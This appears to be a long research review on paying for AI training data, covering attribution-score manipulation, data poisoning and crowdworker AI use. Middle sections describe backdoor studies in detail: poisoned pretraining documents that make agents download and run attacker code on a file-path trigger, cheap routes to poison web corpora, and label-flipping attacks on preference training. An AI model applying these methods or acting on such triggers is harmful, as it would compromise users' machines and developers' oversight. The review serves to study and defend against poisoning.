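Keating and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a very small language model with about 11 million weights, on 20 popular public-domain books. They treated 15 of the books as owed payment and five as free to the developer, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions. The model then continued 200 excerpts, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the third party found the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores and split the payment equally among them. Before any further training, 72 cents of each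 dollar went to the 15 books owed payment under both TRAK and LoGra, close to the 75 cents expected from their share of the books.

The developer then trained the model further on the authors' books. In stronger versions, it also made the model "unlearn" the free books by training it to predict them worse. The table compares each version with the original model. Accuracy is the share of characters the model predicted correctly in passages of the authors' books that were left out of its training. For the last column, GPT-4o read each continuation and guessed which of the 20 books it most resembled.

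| Further training | Cut in authors' pay, TRAK | Cut in authors' pay, LoGra | Accuracy on authors' text | Continuations matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| On the authors' books | 9.1% | 6.9% | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| The same, with mild unlearning of the free books | 35.8% | 15.3% | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, with strong unlearning | 62.5% | 16.7% | 48.4% | 82.1% |

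Individual authors can lose far more than the average. With strong unlearning, the worst-hit author lost 89% of their pay under TRAK and 43% under LoGra. A developer can also target a single author. In an illustration with a model trained on only two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, the *Star Wars* share of the payment for a passage about Luke and the Death Star fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

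Keating and colleagues explain these results by the size of the gradients. A model makes little error on a passage it has learned well, so that passage's gradient is small. Further training on the authors' books shrinks their gradients, while unlearning the free books enlarges theirs. Since large gradients tend to produce high scores, free passages move into the top 1,000. In the two-weight example, the well-learned passage scores lower even though only its gradient points in the right direction. Wang and colleagues' sellers exploit the same weakness to raise their own scores by making their images hard to predict.

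The loss of accuracy considerably weakens the headline figure. A model that predicts 48% of characters correctly is much worse than one that predicts 68%, and a company would accept the damage only if it saved more in royalties than it lost in sales. Keating and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it preserves the model's ordinary usefulness, and the strongest version arguably fails that test. The judge's verdict is weak evidence to the contrary. Picking one book from a list of 20 is easy if the text mentions a familiar name, and overlearning a book may make a model's text more recognisable while making the model less useful.

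The smaller effect is more worrying in practice. Further training on licensed books is ordinary, and it cut the authors' pay by 7% to 9% without any unlearning. Accuracy fell here too, by 7.6 points, which Keating and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting, meaning that the model learned the training text too exactly to do well on new passages. A competent developer would try to avoid overfitting, and nobody has shown whether pay would still fall without it. If it did, a developer could underpay authors unintentionally by training further on their books.

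### What this means for real royalties

These experiments show that the scores can move in the wrong direction, and they identify a plausible reason, but they don't measure how much money a real scheme would lose. NanoGPT was trained on its 20 books 41 times, whereas large language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so how well they learn may vary less from one work to another. The sellers in Wang and colleagues' tests supplied up to a few percent of the data, a share that almost no individual could supply to a frontier model. Fine-tuning sets are a more realistic target because they are small enough for one contributor to matter.

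The simulations also leave out most of what restrains people in real markets. No seller risked losing a contract, and no developer risked a lawsuit from authors whose income had collapsed. But the simulated developer lacked information that a real one would probably have. A company that pays royalties every quarter sees how much it owes each time, and could learn which training choices reduce the bill.

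Better scoring might remove some of the problem. If the score in the two-weight example measured only direction, the relevant passage would get 1 and the odd one about 0.45, reversing their order. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) rescale gradients this way in *Under the Influence* to stop outliers from dominating. It is an open question whether rescaling would also undo the shift that Keating and colleagues found, and a seller or developer who knew about the rescaling could look for changes that affect direction instead.

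A change to the contract could more simply remove part of the developer's motive to cheat. In Keating and colleagues' setup, the developer saves money because it keeps any share that moves to the free books. If it owed the authors a fixed sum and used scores only to divide that sum among them, it would gain nothing by lowering all their scores together. It could still favour one author over another, and sellers would still want to inflate their own scores. Some music-rights organisations already back payment by attribution, so these details of the payment rule now have some practical importance.

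### Scores as evidence of origin

Auditors could also use attribution scores to look for the documents that taught a model a false claim or a harmful habit. The scores are imperfect even when nobody cheats. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew where the model had learned it. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. A score estimates an item's effect on an output and does not record where the content came from.

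Payment makes attribution scores less reliable as evidence, because it gives data suppliers and model developers a reason to change them. An auditor who finds that a free book outranks a licensed one can't tell whether the free book shaped the output or the developer taught the model to predict it badly. Developers can also use attribution to find poisoned or mislabelled items, by looking for unusual influence. If sellers earn more for items with unusual influence, they will supply more of them, and a poisoned item will probably be harder to pick out.

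People outside the company can't easily use common sense to check the scores either. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the similarity of two pieces of music, as measured by computer, and how much one had influenced the other, except for the few most influential pieces. How closely a generated song resembles a musician's work may therefore be a poor guide to whether the musician deserves payment for it.

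Using several scoring methods would help. TRAK and LoGra gave the authors the same share of the original model's payments but very different shares after strong unlearning, so a wide gap between methods could serve as a warning. An auditor would have to choose the methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim about influence.

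Contribution-based payment could still improve auditability by giving a third party more access. To calculate the payments in Keating and colleagues' design, the third party needs the training data and the model that the developer actually uses, which is far more than outsiders normally get. It could then compare the data directly with delivery records and contracts, which do not change when the developer trains the model further.

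## Experiments on how little poisoned data is needed

An attacker who poisons data wants the model to misbehave, unlike a seller who inflates an attribution score. Often the attacker wants this only in response to a trigger, such as an odd string of characters in a user's request. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger. How well payment can protect a corpus therefore depends partly on how many bad items an attacker must get into it.

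### From a percentage to a fixed number

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data. In one earlier pretraining experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and the number would rise as developers trained on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document began as normal text and switched to random gibberish after a trigger. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish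 after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents was enough for the backdoor to work at every model size tested, but 100 was not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned items also mattered more than their share in two smaller experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weights model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

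Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. Clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to respond to it differently, which probably helps the attacker. If so, adding a million clean licensed articles to a poisoned web corpus would leave the 250 poisoned documents about as effective as before.

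Writing gibberish is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents are enough to produce more complex behaviour. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the later training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The share of bad data still matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This decline was roughly proportional to the poisoned share raised to a power that varied with the model's size and the length of training. When paid contractors paste in chatbot answers to save time, the damage depends on how many do it, so a developer can limit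 it by keeping them a small minority. But a saboteur who wants a backdoor may need only a fixed number of items, however many honest contractors there are.

### Harder behaviours and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They built agents that carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the machine. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data for fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

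The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could come up in ordinary work at Anthropic. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. Against the largest model (4 billion weights), the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. Against the smallest (600 million weights), it succeeded on 13.1% and 2.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

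Poisoned documents that stated the rule in passing, as a technical note might, worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time using passing statements and 3.2% of the time using sample conversations. Someone checking the data for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective documents.

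These results don't extend the finding about 250 documents to harmful agents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% for a comparable model with the full amount. They tested this in a single training run and did not try small amounts with the stronger trigger. They also trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so the comparison between sizes can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters.

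A less secretive attack faded much more after clean fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean data, the gap shrank from 19 points to less than 3. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoor better. The two studies used different behaviours, fine-tuning data and measures, so it isn't clear which trend would hold for a frontier model.

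### Changing the web before a developer copies it

All these experiments placed the poison directly in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could get it there. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, for $60.

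That would have been more than enough for some attacks. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and succeeded in 60% of their attempts to make the resulting model mislabel a chosen picture. They also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

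Their other attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers often train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied. The bad edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying the snapshot so that it could include later corrections. For the image datasets, they recommended publishing a digital fingerprint of each file so that users could detect changes.

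The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, now sells a data feed with information that can help customers avoid poisoned edits. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary*, each article comes with a revision number and the editor's name, account age and edit count. In May 2024, Wikimedia Enterprise added an estimate of the probability that other editors will undo the latest change. In an example from *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, that probability is 74%, and the customer can wait for the next revision instead of taking the risky one.

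The feed doesn't reject bad edits by itself. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals*, the signals don't filter edits or judge whether they are good, so a customer who ignores them is as exposed as before. A patient attacker with an old account and a plausible writing style might also get a low risk estimate. Wikimedia Enterprise describes Wikipedia's standard as "verifiability, not truth", and a false statement with a respectable-looking source may survive for a long time. One of the feed's newer formats omits the reference to the previous version, although customers can request it separately.

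It is also doubtful that much of this protection comes from payment. A free account includes the same kinds of data, with monthly snapshots and a limited number of requests. Paying customers mainly get larger volumes, fresher updates and support. The protection comes from the record of each edit, which the fees may help maintain.

An attacker who can't predict which pages a developer will copy could post on many of them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often posts in public comment sections would reach a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed. Placing 250 documents would therefore take roughly 190,000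 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers did not test this on real websites, many of which may block automated posts.

### Poisoning through human ratings

Raters who compare a model's answers can deliberately choose the wrong one, though they usually can't add documents. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied how few choices a malicious annotator has to reverse to push the model towards a target, if the annotator can change only the choice between two given answers.

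The analysis concerns the reward model, a program that learns to predict raters' choices and then grades the language model during training. Suppose the reward model scores answers only by length. In ten comparisons, raters chose an answer 100 words shorter than the alternative, and in two others they chose one 500 words shorter. Reversing the ten choices has the same effect on the reward model as reversing the two, because only the total difference in length matters (10 × 100 = 2 × 500). An attacker who knows this can reverse two choices instead of ten.

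Real reward models use thousands of features, but there are often far more comparisons than features, so many different sets of reversals have the same effect. Kusaka and colleagues' method takes an existing attack and finds one that gets the same result with fewer reversals. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the number of reversals needed, which a developer could use to estimate how far an untrusted annotator with a given number of ratings could move the model. The analysis assumes the attacker knows the whole dataset and how the reward model represents each answer, so a contractor who sees only their own tasks would do worse.

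Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models, they showed that each reversed choice shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, which is at most 2β, where β is a setting that the developer chooses. If the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target with strength *G*, the attacker needs at least

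*G* / (2β)

reversals. With *G* = 30 and β = 0.1, that is 150. Finding the smallest set that works can be computationally very hard, and the attacks that Yang and colleagues tried on a public dataset of human preferences did not always find it.

*G* is a sum over all the honest comparisons, so it usually grows with the dataset. A fixed number of reversals should therefore lose its effect as the developer collects more ratings, whereas the 250 documents worked at every scale. This is probably because an attacker who wants the model to favour long answers in general has to outweigh every rater who honestly prefers short ones, while the honest data contains almost nothing that would counteract a backdoor with a nonsense trigger.

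Attackers who add new comparisons instead of reversing existing ones may face a similar obstacle. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves upper bounds on the number of additions required that grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. Yang and colleagues cite this as evidence that injection attacks need a large poisoned set, but the upper bounds show only that a large set is sufficient. The paper's lower bound doesn't grow with the dataset, so an attack with far fewer additions could still exist.

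In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The developer assumes that an attacker has reversed at most *K* choices, and removes the *K* comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect. In the length example with *K* = 2, these are the two whose answers differ in length by 500 words. The developer doesn't need to know which choices are dishonest, because the size of the effect depends on the two answers, not on which one the rater picked. A gentler version gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

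For the same simplified class of models, the researchers proved a limit on how far any attack of up to *K* reversals can move the model. Their tests on three preference datasets suggest that removal helps most when the attacker has targeted the high-impact comparisons. But the developer also loses honest ratings, often the ones the model would have learned most from.

Payment records could make this defence more practical. A developer that pays raters knows how many comparisons each account has labelled and could set *K* to the largest number from any one account. That would protect against a saboteur who uses a single account, but not one who uses several.

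### Reading an archive to look for poison

The small number of poisoned documents also creates a problem for auditors. Suppose that a developer licenses an archive of one million articles and 250 of them are poisoned. A randomly chosen article is clean with probability 0.99975, so the chance that *n* articles are all clean is about 0.99975ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad article, an auditor has to read enough of them to bring this figure down to 5%:

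*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99975 ≈ 12,000.

Reading 12,000 articles at five minutes each would take an auditor 1,000 hours. If the archive held ten million articles and the same 250 poisoned ones, the auditor would have to read about 120,000. Auditing therefore takes more work as the archive grows, though an attacker may not need to do more to poison it.

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises a poisoned article on sight. That is reasonable for a page of gibberish, but not for an ordinary technical note that mentions a file path. If readers recognise only one bad article in ten, they again have to read about 120,000 articles from the archive of one million. That would take one person about five years of full-time work.

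Finding one poisoned article doesn't make the archive safe. If 250 of its million articles are poisoned, a random sample of 12,000 would contain about three of them on average, leaving 247. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but to cut the number from 250 to 100, a reviewer who recognized every poisoned article would have to read about 600,000 articles chosen at random.

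A good provenance record would be much more useful here than reading more articles. If the seller can identify who supplied the bad article, the buyer can examine everything else from that person. If the archive lists only the publisher's name, the auditor has to search for similar text and hope that the attacker reused a phrase or a trigger.

### Attackers in scraped, licensed and paid data

None of these experiments varied whether or how contributors were paid, so they can't show whether payment makes poisoning easier or harder. The comparison below is an inference from their results and from how each kind of data reaches a developer.

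| | Scraped web | Licensed archive | Paid annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone who can publish a page, post a comment or buy an expired domain | Anyone whose work the seller publishes | Anyone who passes recruitment or obtains a worker's account |
| Cost to the attacker | Low per attempt, but few attempts reach the corpus | Low on an open forum, higher where editors select the work | Time spent on recruitment and tasks, partly or wholly covered by wages |
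| Identity checks | Often none | Left to the seller | Usually some, but people can share or sell accounts |
| Items one person controls | Potentially thousands, through automation | From a few articles to thousands of forum posts | Perhaps hundreds or thousands, all linked to an account |

A licence makes poisoning harder only if the seller controls who can contribute. A newspaper's editors would probably notice a stranger trying to publish 250 articles. Nearly anyone can still post on a forum such as Reddit, so an attacker needs no more access than before. The licence may even help the attacker, because developers discard most of the raw web but have less reason to discard most of an archive they paid for.

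An attacker working as a paid annotator can poison fewer items, but each one probably has more influence, because annotators' work goes into the small datasets of the later training stages and less clean training follows to weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. One contractor could write that many. Hu and colleagues assume that the data for these stages are usually private and safe, but Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply them. They add that researchers have studied this route less. Some annotators have admitted to sabotaging their work.

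Developers also have the most control over annotation. They can limit how many items they accept from each person, give the same task to several people and trace a bad item to an account. None of these is easy with anonymous web pages. But false names weaken these measures too. With ten rented accounts, an attacker could submit 500 items under a limit of 50 per account.

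## Experiments and surveys on pay, effort and honesty

A developer that worries about careless or dishonest annotators could try paying them more. The faking model predicts that higher pay gives able workers more reason to stay honest but also attracts people who can't do the work. The model assumes workers care only about money, so experiments are needed to show how real people respond. Many of the experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers post short tasks at a fixed price and workers choose which to do.

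### Whether higher pay improves the work

In 2009, Mason and Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers to put images in order and to find words in a jumble of letters. The workers could do as many tasks as they liked. Higher-paid workers did more tasks but did them no better. They also thought the work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't make them try harder. Workers did put in more effort when Mason and Watts paid for a completed batch rather than for each task, according to *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013).

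Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve quality too. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents before hearing about any bonus. One group then got no bonus, another got $1 whatever they did, and a third got $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Under the site's normal terms, workers in both bonus groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without a bonus. Only some workers earned the conditional bonus, so average pay was 97 cents in that group, compared with $1.50 where everyone got the bonus.

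Customers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for bad work, and a refusal also lowers the worker's approval rating. To see how much this mattered, Ho and colleagues promised half of the workers their 50 cents if they found just one mistake. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. The risk of refusal improved the work about as much as tripling the pay did.

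Ho and colleagues suggest that higher pay works through the same fear, since a worker has more to lose if the customer rejects the work. This fits the faking model but not all of their results. Their averages imply that the unconditional dollar also led workers who had the guarantee, and so had little to fear, to find about 1.5 more mistakes. Perhaps those workers didn't fully believe the promise, or were grateful for the money. In a second experiment, workers looked for differences between pairs of pictures. Those who learned of an extra dollar after accepting the job did no better than those who knew about it from the start, which counts against gratitude, at least for a surprise.

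The size of the bonus mattered more than the target. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect on proofreading, and workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. Targets of 25% and 75% of the mistakes led to similar gains, although the gain at 25% was statistically weaker. A target of 100% produced no clear gain, possibly because some workers thought they couldn't reach it and gave up.

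Ho and colleagues found that bonuses made no significant difference when people transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. Workers without a bonus already got 95% of the handwritten words right, so there was little to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but trying harder didn't seem to help them understand an accent. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, whereas time and accuracy were unrelated in both transcription tasks. These are correlations across four tasks, but they support the idea that performance pay helps when extra effort improves the work. For example, a bonus might get a chemist to recheck a worked solution, but it won't teach someone chemistry.

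Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a performance bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort, but changing the bonus from one task to the next affected both. Ho and colleagues reply that one such experiment had no group without a bonus, and that even its smallest bonus was four times the base payment, so workers in every group may already have been trying their hardest. In a trial described in Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief*, higher pay sometimes made workers label tweets less accurately. This is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers struggled to recruit enough people and had to change the trial's aims.

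All of these experiments measured quality against known answers. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* warns that their results may not apply to work without an objective standard, such as opinion surveys. Much of what AI developers buy, including ratings of which answer is better, has no such standard.

Chatbots create another problem for performance bonuses, which could now improve accuracy while damaging provenance. A worker in 2015 could earn the proofreading bonus only by reading carefully, but a worker today could paste the article into a chatbot. The bonus would then reward whoever used the best chatbot, and the customer would get a more accurate list of mistakes with a false record of who found them.

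### Whether money displaces other motives

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that relying on money is a mistake because payment erodes intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something because it is interesting or worthwhile. Psychologists call this crowding out. In their account, as workers lose interest, platforms raise pay and tighten control to keep quality up. Workers then focus on finishing quickly, and the quickest way is to use a chatbot. Santy and colleagues recommend using money sparingly and designing tasks that people want to do.

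In 1973, Lepper and colleagues published an experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. The researchers promised some of the children a reward, surprised others with one and gave the rest nothing. Once the rewards had stopped, the children who had expected one spent less of their free time drawing than the others did. Judges also rated the drawings these children had made for the reward as slightly worse.

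One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour. A child who draws for a prize may conclude that the prize was the reason. Another explanation is that a reward makes the activity feel like an obligation.

The experiment applies only loosely to annotation. The children enjoyed drawing before anyone paid them, but few people grade chatbot answers for fun, so there is less enjoyment to lose. The clearest effect also appeared after the rewards stopped, and a developer mainly cares about work done while it is paying. The experiment is more relevant to people who already contribute for free, such as Wikipedia editors. Paying them for each edit might reduce their interest, and the encyclopedia could suffer if the payments later stopped.

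Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 papers on pay for performance in laboratory experiments. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, this pay improved average performance on tasks where more effort leads to better results. That counts against a general crowding-out effect on paid work, though it doesn't show what happens to people's interest afterwards. Very small payments may be an exception. Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from intelligence tests and found that those offered a large enough bonus for correct answers scored better than those offered no bonus, while those offered a tiny one scored worse.

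Social and psychological appeals haven't worked well as a substitute for money. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. These included telling workers to do the right thing, warning them that someone would review their answers, and fining them for disagreeing with others, according to Horton and Shaw's slides on the project, *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*. The social and psychological schemes had no measurable effect, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Workers under the two best schemes, which tied pay to other workers' answers, averaged almost half a correct answer more than the comparison group's 2.08. But everyone in the experiment was working for money, so it can't show how they would have behaved as volunteers.

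Santy and colleagues cite Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source software as places where unpaid people produce some of the best human data. Those communities differ from paid crowds in many ways besides pay. Wikipedia editors choose subjects they know about, build a reputation under a lasting account name, and work in public, where other editors can undo a bad change. A Mechanical Turk worker gets a small part of a stranger's project and often never learns what it was for. If volunteers do better work, any of these differences could be the reason.

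Mao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving paid workers a task similar to one that volunteers already did. Volunteers on the website Planet Hunters look at graphs of a star's brightness and mark the dips that may mean a planet is passing in front of it. The researchers had workers on Mechanical Turk mark graphs that volunteers had already examined. They used 750 graphs without simulated planets and 250 with them, so that they knew the right answers for those 250. With a suitable payment scheme, the paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers and possibly faster.

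Mao and colleagues paid some workers for each graph, some for each dip they marked, and some for their time. Average earnings were about the same under all three schemes, but quality and speed differed significantly. The researchers expected workers to abuse each scheme in a different way, so they made workers spend at least five seconds on a graph, allowed no more than eight marks on each, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Many workers said they stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work, which suggests that paid workers don't care only about pay.

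### Measuring AI use by paid respondents

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise texts. Later studies have found anything from almost no AI use to use by most participants, depending on where and how the researchers looked.

Estimates of how many survey answers are machine-written can depend on the detector. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) tested several language models as detectors on four surveys from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the researchers treated any answer flagged in the older surveys as a false alarm. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of the older answers and 31% of the newer ones. If it caught every machine-written answer and its false alarm rate stayed the same, about 26% of the newer answers were machine-written.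 GPT-4 flagged 42% of the older answers, so it was of little use for this purpose.

Watching how people enter their answers gives better evidence than judging the finished text. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers, and paid them $1.25 for a five-minute survey or $2.50 for a ten-minute one. A program on the survey page recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks, switches to other browser tabs, and whatever participants copied or pasted.

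Someone who copies a question and then pastes in a long passage has probably asked a chatbot. Xu and Malkin counted participants as suspected AI users if they copied a question and then pasted at least ten words, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted to using AI. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's screen, and deleted those words before submitting the answer.

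| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Suspected AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0 |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes | 49 | 41 (84%) |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | 51 | At least 14 (27%), by a different method |

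The gap between the two platforms is far too large to be chance, and the rate of pay can't explain it, because people on both platforms got $1.25 for the same five-minute survey. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Xu and Malkin think this may indicate coordinated participation. If a few people were running many accounts, the survey had the same problem with false names that threatens contribution-based payment.

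Screening by reputation didn't prevent this. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% and, on Mechanical Turk, at least 100 approved tasks. An approval rate is informative only if customers reject bad work, and many don't. Xu and Malkin themselves paid everyone, including those they suspected. They want platforms to make misconduct easier to report and to stop offenders from opening new accounts. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, put the responsibility on the researchers who use the platforms.

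The request not to use AI is harder to judge. Participants read that the researchers needed "real opinions of real people" and had to say whether they agreed to answer without AI. Suspected use fell from four people to none, which could easily be chance. The request is still worth making because it takes almost no effort, but this result doesn't show that it works.

Suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk was lower when copy and paste was blocked, but useless answers seem to have taken its place. These came from 29% of participants and included "traffic jam" in response to a question about combining personal data. Keystroke records were missing for 14% of the responses, possibly because participants had disabled the recording program. Some answers still looked machine-written, including a 72-word one about wanting to have dinner with Ada Lovelace.

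These figures lack ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who used AI. Xu and Malkin developed their rules from the same responses they then applied them to. They had hoped to get known cases from a pilot study that randomly assigned 88 students to use a chatbot or not, but the students behaved too differently from people online. The rules would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer and would wrongly flag someone who wrote their own answers in a word processor. They also can't distinguish someone who asked a chatbot to correct their grammar from someone who asked it for an opinion.

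The study also gives little clear evidence of how AI users differ from other people. The suspected AI users did worse on a reading comprehension question (67% correct, against 91% for everyone else), although chatbots can answer such questions easily. But 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the other participants came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect differences between the platforms more than AI use.

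Keystroke records may also become less useful as people hand whole surveys to AI agents that control a web browser. Xu and Malkin tested three of these agents in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent refused to fill in the survey in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude agent often completed the ordinary version, but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed the version with that request in 7 of 30 attempts. Claude's agent entered text without producing the usual typing or pasting signals, so the rules about copying and pasting would have missed it. However, the absence of any typing was itself suspicious. Both agents that completed surveys nearly always identified themselves as AI when a survey included that question, though a user could try instructing them to lie.

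### What researchers do with suspect answers

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online crowds, 44 had at some point noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These figures don't measure how many of the answers were AI-written. The share of researchers who received such answers is probably higher, since those who noticed none may have missed them.

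This matters for training data because 38 of the 100 had collected answers to train models. Of the 44 who noticed AI use, 25 removed the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, and 6 kept them without special treatment (some did more than one). A label preserves some of the data's provenance. Without one, a suspect answer enters the dataset as human writing, and anyone who later buys or downloads the dataset has no record of the suspicion.

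The researchers mostly relied on weak clues to identify AI use. The two most common were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Speed may be a poor guide. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for other participants, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only nine researchers had workers who volunteered that they had used AI.

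It is hard to punish workers fairly when the clues to dishonesty are unreliable. Seventeen of the 44 rejected suspect work, seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action against the workers. Leniency protects honest workers from false accusations, but it also lets dishonest workers keep good approval ratings that the next customer may rely on.

People also use chatbots to answer questions for reasons other than money. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

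### Paying people for data they already have

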